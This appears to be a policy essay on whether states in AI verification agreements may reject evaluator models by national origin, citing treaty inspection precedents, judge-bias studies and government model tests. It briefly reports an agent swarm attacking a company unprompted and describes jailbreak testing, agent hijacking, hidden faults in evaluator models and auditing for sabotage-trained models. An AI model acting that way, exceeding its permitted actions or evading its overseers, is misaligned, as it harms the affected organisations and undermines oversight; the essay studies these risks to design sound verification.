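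There is a good argument for letting companies start by choosing their own evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in development. Its main example is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. A tester needs to be inside the company to see such behaviour early. Companies will probably open up more to testers they have chosen, so an uninvited inspectorate might see less, though it might also be more independent.

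Apollo Research also obtained from OpenAI the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can still restrict the work, but readers of Apollo's reports can learn about the restrictions and discount the findings accordingly. The IAEA's additional protocol has a similar effect by requiring a state to put each rejection of an inspector in writing.

The American government has so far let the companies choose. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is not binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First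 Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, quoting Semafor. Its deadlines do not specify who may serve as an auditor.

There are few qualified auditors. METR already works inside two of the six companies, and the others may well approach the same few organisations. A tester that depends on invitations from six companies has some reason not to offend any of them, although there is no public evidence that this has softened a finding. Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should have access to.

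In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for future legislation. Companies now choose their own evaluators, so none of them needs a right to object. If a law took that choice away, they would probably ask for one.

### Rivals that test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests.

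Each company used its own questions and graders, and neither seems to have asked for a say in the other's choices. Either could have declined to take part, and they were going to evaluate each other. The American–Soviet missile treaties relied on the same reciprocity.

One of OpenAI's tests used a published tool called StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give forbidden help. The tool does most of the work without people:

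1. It starts from a set of forbidden requests, of which OpenAI selected 60.
2. A library of known tricks rewrites each request in about 20 ways. It may translate the request into another language, add distracting instructions, or ask how people did the forbidden thing in the past.
3. The model under test answers all of them, which comes to about 1,200 prompts.
4. An automated grader scores each answer for "badness".
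5. The tool takes the 10 percent of attempts that did the most harm, subtracts each badness score from one and reports the average. A perfect score is 1.

Staff then read a large selection of the answers that the grader had marked as failures.

The fifth step makes the result very sensitive to the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 20 versions of one request, and the grader gives 18 answers a badness of 0, one a badness of 0.5 and one a badness of 1. The worst 10 percent are the last two, so the model scores (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25. If the answer graded 1 was actually harmless, the correct score is (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75. One mistake in 20 grades lowers the score by two thirds, because the score depends only on the worst grades, and these include any harmless answers that the grader wrongly marked as very bad.

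The Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's best reasoning models, but after reading the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. The errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

In one case, a landlord who despised disabled people and the elderly asked what he could tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Claude Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader correctly counted this as resistance. Claude Opus 4 told him to judge applicants on lawful criteria, such as credit and rental history, and apply them equally to everyone. The grader counted this as a failure.

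According to OpenAI, the grader typically made mistakes when a model subtly declined or redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing. OpenAI did not attribute these mistakes to the grader's origin, and a grader from another company might have made them too. But a developer whose models refuse subtly could score badly under such a grader without anyone intending it. OpenAI's staff found the problem by reading transcripts and published it although it made a competitor look better, which an inspected party could not count on every rival to do.

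Another test was probably too easy on Claude. OpenAI's testers had developed conversations to try to talk particular models out of their developer's instructions, then replayed them unchanged to other models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had expected because the conversations targeted its own models.

The grader raised false alarms against the rival's models, and the replayed conversations may have missed weaknesses that only those models had. Inspectorates worry about both kinds of error. Neither required bad faith, and both arose because the tester's tools suited its own products best.

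### Tests that the developer did not request

On 30 September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, so other Chinese developers can expect to be evaluated too. CAISI compared the three models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

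Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents based on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

NIST does not mention asking DeepSeek for permission, and CAISI did not need it because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. DeepSeek had no way to object to the tester, the private questions or the graders. NIST's announcement does not name any model used for grading.

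Some findings depend more than others on who does the grading. In a simulated environment, it is fairly easy to establish whether an agent has downloaded malware. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That finding depends on who decides what is misleading. If an inspectorate presented it to the Chinese government, the government would surely object to the choice of judge, with some justification. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, added to the grounds for objection when he presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates".

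Because the weights are public, Chinese researchers could repeat the tests that used public benchmarks and dispute the results, but they could not repeat the tests that used private benchmarks. CAISI's approach also works only for models with published weights. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can close the tester's account, which corresponds to a state refusing inspectors access to a plant.

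Government institutes also test models together. NIST lists joint work by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and key testing practices from an international network of such institutes. In late 2024 the American and British institutes together tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The governments supplied the testers, but the companies gave access voluntarily and could have ended the tests by withdrawing it.

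Two institutes can check each other's questions and grades, which reduces the influence of either country's tools. This is easier for Britain and the United States because they are allies and the companies under test came from one of the two. A joint test by American and Chinese institutes would be much closer to what an AI agreement needs, but much harder to arrange.

### The EU's procedure for objecting to an expert

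Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a company's general-purpose model without the company's consent. It may do so to check compliance or investigate serious risks, and may appoint independent experts as evaluators. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that does not provide it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission invites applications and can keep a standing list of experts to choose from. It can also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly, or hire experts through the EU's ordinary purchasing rules. The developer, which the regulation calls the "provider", does not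 receive a list of candidates and cannot reject any of them.

A provider can object to an expert only after the appointment, and only on the grounds that the expert does not meet the AI Act's criteria, which are expertise, independence from AI developers and the ability to work diligently and objectively. Article 3(5) lets the provider submit "reasoned observations", and the Commission may then end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

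This resembles a challenge for cause in arbitration, but it is much harder to win. FINRA removes an arbitrator if it is reasonable to infer bias, whereas the provider must prove its case beyond any real doubt. Even then, the Commission, which appointed the expert, "may" dismiss them but does not have to. The regulation sets no deadline for an answer and does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime.

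If the Commission appointed an evaluator to test a company's model, the company could submit observations beforehand, but the evaluator would still start work unless the Commission chose to withdraw the appointment.

The text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. The clause on dismissal refers to observations under paragraph 4 of Article 3, but that paragraph is about confidentiality, and the right to submit observations is in paragraph 5. The Commission would presumably read the clause as its drafters intended.

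The regulation prevents most indirect ways of obstructing an expert. The Commission can require access to the model's weights and everything else that the provider's employees can see, and the provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The provider may also have to turn off any logging that would record what the Commission does with the model, because it could otherwise collect the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

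The regulation does not mention the AI models that an expert might use to question the system or grade its answers. The developer therefore has no express right to object to an evaluator model, though it could try to object on two of the existing grounds.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with the provider under test "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. An expert who pays OpenAI for a model that grades transcripts has such a contract. A strict reading of this rule would exclude almost everyone who uses AI to test AI, but the Commission only has to take the contract into account, and it would probably regard an ordinary subscription as too minor to matter.

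Confidentiality looks like a more promising ground for objection, because the Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets. If Ms Weber sent transcripts of a company's unreleased model to a competitor's servers for grading, the company would have a serious complaint. She could avoid this by running the grader on her own machines.

The Commission can leave developers so little say because it is a public authority with power over companies that sell in its market, and it can fine those that resist. An international inspectorate would have no comparable power over a state that rejected its experts, as the IAEA found in Iran.

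### How much of the questioning AI models already do

The share of testing that AI models now do is hard to express as a single figure, but in many large tests people read only a sample of the results. In the *AuditBench* study, a model even chose the sample.

AI models increasingly do the questioning as well. Anthropic has published Petri, an open-source auditing tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that Anthropic built for its own audits, one of which investigates a model by chatting with it and analysing data. In trials the agents uncovered hidden goals and worrying behaviour and built safety tests, and Anthropic has used them to help audit models such as Claude 4. Anthropic built both Claude 4 and the agents that examined it, which is normal for internal checks but is what an inspectorate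 would want to avoid.

Another experiment by Anthropic suggests that automated auditing still works better with a person involved. The company trained three of five models to commit sabotage without hiding it, then tested whether auditors could find them. A human auditor working with automated tools identified all three with more than 97 percent confidence, and put the chance that either harmless model was a saboteur at under 50 percent. The automated agent working alone exposed only one of the three.

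Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and newer agents may well do better. Still, the experiment suggests that an evaluator model alone may not be enough for an inspection. A state that accepted the model but rejected the person who reads its output could have prevented two of this audit's three detections. Anthropic could run the test only because it knew which models were saboteurs, and a substitution test would also need models with known faults.

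### What proposals for AI agreements provide

Proposals for verifying AI agreements have focused on whether states could check each other at all. Scher and Thiergart name three main difficulties in evaluating another country's models: ensuring that the evaluator receives the model the country really uses, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. They do not include disputes over who supplies the evaluator.

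If a sealed computing environment runs only code that both sides have approved, and the evaluator model is part of that code, either state can reject the model by withholding approval, without giving a reason. This right is open-ended, like the one in the ordinary IAEA agreement, except that the state uses it before testing starts. Silence does not count as acceptance, because code does not run until both sides approve it.

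A right of rejection is harder to apply to evaluator models than to human inspectors. A state that has accepted a human inspector does not have to accept her again, even after she has had 20 more years of training. An evaluator model changes whenever its developer updates it, and a sealed environment that checks files would treat each new version as new code. If the inspectorate updated its evaluator every six months to keep up with the models under test, each state would have two chances a year to refuse it. If it kept the version that every state had approved, the evaluator would soon fall behind the systems it was supposed to examine.

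Scher and Thiergart also propose that countries design AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. An inspected state could find it easier to accept an evaluator built to such a standard, whatever its origin, if the state could confirm that the maker had followed the standard.

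Some of their other methods, such as interviews and protection for whistleblowers, would not need an evaluator model. They expect both to be effective and note that both have strong precedents. Interviews would bring back the ordinary dispute about people, because a state could object to the interviewer.

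## Should a state be able to reject an evaluator model because of its origin?

No treaty gives a state an origin veto over the evaluator models of a country or developer, and the nearest precedent is the American ban on IAEA inspectors from listed countries. A government that wanted the right in an AI agreement could argue for it from four premises:

1. The inspected party bears the harm if an evaluator model is biased or leaks what it learns.
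2. An evaluator's origin predicts whether it is biased or leaks.
3. Cheaper protections do not remove the risk.
4. Losing the evaluator costs verification little.

If all four are true, there is a good case for letting the inspected party reject evaluators by origin, but the argument fails if any is false.

### Who bears the risk

An evaluator model has access to things a company wants to keep from its rivals, such as an unreleased model and ways to make it misbehave. If a competitor gets this information, the company is harmed, not the inspectorate. A false alarm could also hurt the inspected party by driving away the company's customers or bringing sanctions on its state. And an evaluator skilled enough to test for cyberattacks could do damage inside the company's network if something went wrong.

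Other states bear the risk of the opposite mistake, a missed violation. If an evaluator overlooks a model that helps people attack power grids, the blackout may happen anywhere. A state that swaps a strong evaluator for a weak one lowers its own risk of leaks and false alarms but raises everybody else's risk from missed violations. Bearing a risk also does not usually entitle someone to choose who judges them. For example, a criminal defendant has more to lose than anyone else at the trial but does not choose the judge.

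A supporter of the veto can answer that a state, unlike a defendant, takes part voluntarily and will stay out of an agreement if the risk looks too great. This is a good argument for protecting the inspected party somehow, but it does not show that the protection has to be a veto.

### Whether origin predicts bias

Most of the evidence on bias comes from experiments in which one model, called a judge, grades other models' answers. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues showed that judges could recognise their own summaries of news articles and preferred them. Newer experiments have found the same preference in the models that have since replaced them.

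*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. Each model answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without seeing which model had written them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

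All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so the most. The published averages imply that it gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7 out of eight, while the other judges gave them about 4.7.

| Judge | Developer's country | Places by which it favoured its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | United States | 2.22 |
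| Gemini 3.7 Flash | United States | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | China | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | United States | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | 0.32 |

The two Chinese judges were less biased than the average American one. Two models are a poor sample of a country's models, but bias varies so much among the American judges that knowing a judge is American barely helps predict how biased it is.

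When the judges were told who had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the grading criteria left it almost unchanged. The judges were therefore probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. The bias was about half as large when they ranked simulated doctor-patient conversations. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment cannot establish which judges were right.

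Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour models from their own family even when they never grade their own answers. They used two American model families, Llama and Gemma, and two Chinese ones, Qwen and Yi. Judges from all four families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Each comparison split one point between the two answers. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62 percent of the available points, while the other three judges gave the same answers 54 percent. All four families showed such a gap, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

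If the researchers had only compared how each judge treated its own model family with how it treated the others, Qwen would have looked strongly biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. This would have misled an inspectorate, and a state looking for a reason to reject a Chinese evaluator could publish the Qwen figure in good faith.

The order of the answers affected the judge's choice more than model family did. In 55 percent of pairs, the judge chose a different winner when the two answers swapped places. This fault has nothing to do with origin, and an inspectorate can reduce it by running every comparison in both orders. The four model families date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

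An inspection is more like a pass-or-fail test than a ranking, and Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied pass-or-fail tests in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In one experiment, 12 AI judges decided whether computer code would pass 5,685 checks, and their answers were compared with the results of running the code. GPT-5 was right 97 percent of the time, yet it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to do so, and the largest Qwen model showed no clear bias.

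Not every AI judge favours its own answers or model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher marks to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not, and one Llama model gave itself lower marks. In *UDA* (2025), judges' bias on one set of questions ranged from 38 percent against their own answers to 90 percent in their favour.

These experiments mostly show that evaluator models are lenient towards related models, which gives little support to an origin veto. An OpenAI model examining another OpenAI model may pass things it should fail. The inspected company has no reason to object to that evaluator, but the other parties have strong reason to. If the United States and China each rejected the other's models, American laboratories would face only American evaluators, sometimes including their own. The evidence is a good argument for stopping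 developers' models from evaluating their own systems, which is nearly the reverse of letting a state reject foreign evaluators.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the leniency arises partly because a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, whoever made them. If that trend has continued, a foreign evaluator is a less independent check than its origin suggests.

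There is some evidence that judges also treat outsiders unfairly. When a judge compares two answers, favoring its own model family puts the other family at a disadvantage. OpenAI's grader in 2025 also raised more false alarms against Claude than against OpenAI's own models. Awuni and colleagues found that the predictability of a text to the judge accounted statistically for about 61 percent of the family effect, so an unfamiliar style may well lower a foreign model's score. An inspected party can reasonably worry about this, and it can check for the problem by reading the transcripts, as OpenAI's staff did.

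Origin is a better guide when the question is political. *Echoes of Power* (2025) put 50 questions on international affairs to ChatGPT and DeepSeek and found that each model's answers reflected the outlook of the country that produced it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports on the American government's 2025 tests. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese party lines in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models.

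Even for geopolitical bias, a model's origin is only part of the explanation. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 19,712 responses in two languages. It tested each proposition and its reverse, so that a model that agrees with everything would not appear biased. The developer's country, the language of the question and the topic mattered about equally, and all 11 models, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin. An inspectorate can choose the language in which it questions an evaluator, and it can avoid topics such as territorial disputes when it only needs to know whether a chat model gave working instructions for attacking a power grid.

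Origin matters for leaks mainly if the evaluator runs on its maker's servers, where the maker's government could demand the records.

### Whether cheaper protections are enough

An inspectorate can reduce the risk of leaks without giving up the evaluator. It can run the model on an isolated machine, which is simple if the developer has published the weights and otherwise requires the developer's help. It can also restrict the evaluator's output. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement for monitoring a model in everyday use, in which one country supplies a filter that another must run. The filter can output only "permitted" or "not permitted". A committee from several countries, working on computers without an outside connection, could then review the cases the filter flagged.

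*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes a more general version, in which two parties who distrust each other give their secrets to a model that both consider capable and honest. The system prevents the model from remembering the task and limits its output, so that private data cannot leave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds secure hardware, which would give several parties tamper-resistant evidence of what the model computed. China and the United States could then each confirm independently that the approved evaluator had run.

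Evaluator models are mostly proposals. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a jointly trusted evaluator was one to four years away. They warned that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, and that it would have to resist manipulation by the system it was examining. The danger of manipulation is the same whoever built the evaluator.

Bias is easier to reduce than leaks. The inspectorate can test the evaluator on planted cases, have people read the transcripts, or use a panel of judges from several developers. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families lowered the bias without removing it. The panel's make-up also affects the outcome. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing it altered 18.5 percent of results compared with a balanced panel.

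A supporter of the veto will say that all of this overlooks the main worry, a hostile maker. Such a maker could hide unwanted behaviour in a model, and no number of planted cases can rule that out. A government that expects the worst of a rival will therefore still distrust the rival's model after it has passed every test.

The worry is fair, but a hidden fault that made the evaluator overlook violations would harm the other parties, not the inspected company. If the fault made the evaluator invent violations, the company could point to the transcript, which would contain no attack plan. The remaining risks are leaks and sabotage. Running the evaluator on an isolated machine is the right protection against both, provided both sides trust the machine. Until rivals have a machine they both trust, these two risks still support a veto.

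### What verification loses

An evaluator has to understand what it is looking for. To find out whether a system will help attack a power grid, the evaluator must recognise a workable plan and ask for the missing steps. A weak evaluator may accept a vague refusal or dismiss a workable plan as nonsense.

In July 2026 the British and American government institutes compared models on one such skill, cyberattack. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In one test, models attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. A second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control, while the best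 American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

These tests measured how well models attack, which is related to but different from how well they examine other models. Repetition could also make up for some of the gap. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten, while the best model the testers had tried did so in seven. If attempts are independent, an inspectorate that ran each model five times would have a 41 percent chance of at least one success with Kimi K3 (1 − 0.9⁵) and over 99 percent with the best model (1 − 0.3⁵). With 20 attempts, the chance for Kimi K3 would reach 88 percent. More attempts would help much less on the Chrome flaws, where Kimi K3 failed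 every time.

The figures went out of date within three months, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a retrained version of the same model, in October. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the new model's ability to write working attacks. The Next Web reported that it still scored 81 percent on a hacking test on which Kimi K3 had scored 33. Without the reduction, it would have scored 90.5 percent. The reduction makes the model safer to publish but probably somewhat worse at evaluating cyberattack skills, so a developer's safety policy can weaken an evaluator without any bad intent.

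Estimates of the general gap between American and Chinese models also vary. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it put the American lead at roughly eight months. DeepSeek presented the model as about level with current American ones, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI is an American agency, so this is another case in which the evaluator's origin might matter.

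Other measurements compare open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with the leading closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months in September, when the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

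A lag of three months matters little for many inspections, as a supporter of the veto can point out. A model from last spring can be used to check whether a chatbot gives out a recipe for nerve gas. But an inspectorate will mostly want to examine the newest systems, including unreleased ones, and even the best available evaluator may be less capable than the systems it examines.

The number of alternatives matters more than the size of the gap. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 14 important models with published weights from April 2024 to August 2026, of which 11 are Chinese and three are American. The last one it lists from any other country is Mixtral, by the French company Mistral, in December 2023. The closed models at the top are nearly all American. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names four models that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook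 on the index when it came out, two from China and two from the United States.

A veto against one of the two countries therefore removes about half of the capable evaluators, and a veto against both removes nearly all of them. By contrast, when the United States bars IAEA inspectors who are nationals of a few countries, the agency can still choose from staff from nearly 100 countries.

### How an evaluator model differs from a human inspector

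Treaty rules on objections were written for people. Some differences between a model and Ms Weber strengthen the case for refusing the model, and others weaken it.

| | Human inspector | Evaluator model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Each inspector has her own habits and loyalties | Every copy shares the same tendencies |
| Testing in advance | A few exercises, which she will recognise as exercises | Thousands of planted cases |
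| Secrets | She remembers what she saw | The maker may see the logs, but the inspectorate can erase an isolated copy |
| Change over time | The same person for decades | A new version within months |
| Effect of an origin veto | Removes one nationality out of many | May remove every strong evaluator from a leading country |

Every copy of an evaluator model behaves alike, so a fault found in one inspection exists in every copy. This helps the inspected state, which has to prove its complaint only once for it to apply everywhere. But it also means that a bad evaluator does more harm than any single human inspector could.

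The inspectorate can use planted cases to test whether a model is harsher on some countries. Running the model through a thousand imaginary enrichment plants would take an afternoon and give a rough answer. The inspectorate can't test a human inspector such as Ms Weber this way. Origin is a substitute for knowledge about the individual, and with a model the inspectorate can easily get better knowledge.

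Secrets are also easier to protect with a model than with a human inspector, if the inspectorate controls the machine the model runs on. Scher and Thiergart suggest that human inspectors who see sensitive code might have to live on site, with restricted communication to their home country, until the secrets go stale, perhaps for months or a couple of years. Erasing a copy of a model is kinder and more reliable than isolating a person.

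The best argument for letting a state reject a model because of its origin is that models change so quickly. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, according to Lambert's timeline. No version lasts long enough to earn the reputation that an inspector builds over a career. A state could argue that it has to judge by the developer, because only the developer stays the same. But a developer's methods change too, and each new version can be tested on the planted cases before it starts work.

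### Three positions

Under a full veto, a state may reject evaluators by country or developer at any time without giving reasons, much as it may reject inspectors under the ordinary IAEA agreement. The best defence of a full veto is that enemy governments will not let each other's software into their most secret laboratories, and an agreement they refuse to join cannot be used to detect their violations. American officials said much the same about nuclear inspectors in 1981. A veto also spares a state from explaining how its intelligence service learned that a model was unsafe. However, a violator can also use the veto, and it will do so against whichever evaluator worries it most.

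If states had no veto, the inspectorate would choose the evaluator and the inspected state would have to accept it. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to this for instruments, since its members jointly approve the list of equipment. The inspected state would have to rely on other protections, such as isolating the evaluator, disputing its findings, or having a representative present. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a similar protection for interviews, where a researcher's own country might oversee the questioning to guard against misconduct. Having no veto is the hardest option on violators, but it is also hard on an honest state with a real complaint, which would be in roughly the position Iraq was in with UNSCOM. Powerful states would probably refuse to sign.

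Under the remaining position, a state may object only to a named model, and must give a reason that somebody else can check. It might show that the evaluator would send transcripts to its maker, that it failed on planted cases in the inspected party's language, or that its developer competes with the company under test. The model's origin could help support such a reason but would not count as one. Reasons are easy to invent, as American lawyers found when rejecting jurors, so somebody has to rule on them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* mentions an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, as a possible feature of its scheme. A state might find it easier to agree once to a judge than to agree every few months to a new model.

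The evidence favours letting states object to named models over giving them a full veto. Origin helps to predict some risks, such as leaks through a maker's servers or political slant, but a state can describe these risks and others can test for them. The bias that experiments have measured most clearly is leniency towards related models, which an inspected party would not complain about. The case for a full veto is strongest between two hostile powers that share no computing environment they both trust, and it would weaken if they built one.

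### Hard cases

Suppose the inspectorate wants to examine an American laboratory with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has published the weights, so the inspectorate can run a copy on an isolated machine, and the laboratory can download the same files, test them, and confirm that they match. The usual fear of a Chinese inspector, that he will report to Beijing, therefore barely applies. The more serious doubt is whether the model is good enough to catch an American system that is months ahead of it. The other parties have reason to raise that doubt, but the laboratory does not.

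Using an American model to inspect a Chinese laboratory is harder than the reverse. The strongest American models are closed, and China would be right to refuse one that ran on its maker's servers. If the maker instead shipped the weights to China, it would risk losing them to the people under inspection, so it might refuse too. The inspectorate would probably also need a version with the safeguards switched off, because they lead to refusals. The institutes switched them off for the American models in the July tests, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Since China's objection would be to where the model runs, it does not require a rule about American models.

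A third country may reject both American and Chinese models. India, for example, might not want either Washington or Beijing to learn about its laboratories, even if it had no violation to hide. A state that is breaking the agreement could give the same reason. If states had a full veto, the inspectorate could not distinguish the two cases and would have almost no capable models left to send. If states had to give reasons for a rejection, India could ask for an isolated copy. Its response when offered one would help the inspectorate distinguish the two cases, because an honest state would have much less reason to refuse. A panel of models from both countries, or an evaluator that the parties build together, might satisfy India better than either model alone.

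A rule based on origin is hard to apply to models with mixed origins. Suppose a French institute retrains a Chinese model with published weights as an evaluator. If origin means the last developer, the model is now French, and anyone could disguise a model's origin by retraining it briefly. If origin includes every ancestor, a veto on China would also cover the many models that companies elsewhere have built on Chinese ones. Some evidence suggests that ancestry matters. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that four judges of text and images built on Qwen favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings. But retraining can also change a model substantially, and it was enough to turn Kimi K3 into a far stronger one.

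Ancestry can be hidden or disputed as well. Mahmood (2026), a witness from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and that one DeepSeek model often called itself ChatGPT. The committee had concluded in 2025 that such training was highly likely. If so, a state that rejects American evaluators might have to reject DeepSeek, and a state that rejects Chinese ones would be rejecting something partly American. A rule about a named model avoids the question of nationality. The inspectorate would test whether this version of the French institute's evaluator, on this machine, is biased or leaks.

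An objection is most suspicious when it comes after an adverse finding. In the earlier invented example, the first evaluator catches a violation 72 percent of the time and its replacement 27 percent. If country B rejects the first evaluator before the inspection, a violation has a 27 percent chance of being detected. If B can instead wait for the result and have an adverse finding thrown out by rejecting the evaluator, the violation stands only when both evaluators catch it. The chance of that is 19 percent (0.72 × 0.27), assuming that they miss things independently. A late veto therefore helps a violator more than an early one, and the violator doesn't need to use it if the first inspection finds nothing.

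Still, some late objections will be honest. Claude's developer could hardly have complained that OpenAI's grader misread polite refusals before it had misread any. Such a complaint is about particular grades, and the transcripts survive, so people or another model can grade them again while the evaluator stays in place. An inspector's memory of a conversation in a plant manager's office can't be rechecked in this way.

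## Rules that keep objections from stopping verification

Iran, Iraq and Syria each kept inspectors out under different rules. The table compares those rules with those in other treaties, arbitration and the EU's AI Act.

| Case | If the inspected party is silent | Reasons required | When it may object | Who decides | Remedy for abuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA model agreement | The inspector cannot start | None | Any time | The state | The Board considers "repeated refusal" | Iran removed experienced inspectors in 2023, and none is known to have returned |
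| IAEA additional protocol | Accepted after three months | None | Any time | The state | The same | American law bars nationals of listed countries |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | Iraq had no say | No reason was enough | Never | UNSCOM's chairman | Action by the Security Council | Iraq turned Americans away in 1997 and readmitted them after about three weeks |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Accepted after 30 days | None | Until notice of an inspection | The state | Referral to the Executive Council | Syria refused a visa instead, and formal talks stopped for over two and a half years |
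| Test-ban treaty | Accepted after 30 days | None | Until notice of an inspection | The state | Referral to the Executive Council | Not in force |
| START (short-notice inspectors) | The state must answer within 20 days | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or a breach of the rules | Any time | The inspected side | The other side can retaliate | Inspections under its successor stopped in 2020 for other reasons |
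| JAMS arbitration | Accepted after seven days | None for a limited number of strikes | Before the appointment, and later only for cause | JAMS | JAMS appoints somebody | The case goes ahead |
| EU AI Act | No say beforehand | Clear proof that the expert is unfit | After the appointment | The European Commission | The evaluation continues meanwhile | In force since August 2026 |

Under all the ordinary treaties, a state decides for itself whether its objection is justified, while in arbitration and under the AI Act someone else decides. Under the newer multilateral treaties, silence counts as acceptance, and two of them also bar objections once an inspection is due. None of the rules requires anyone to check that a replacement is as good as the inspector being replaced.

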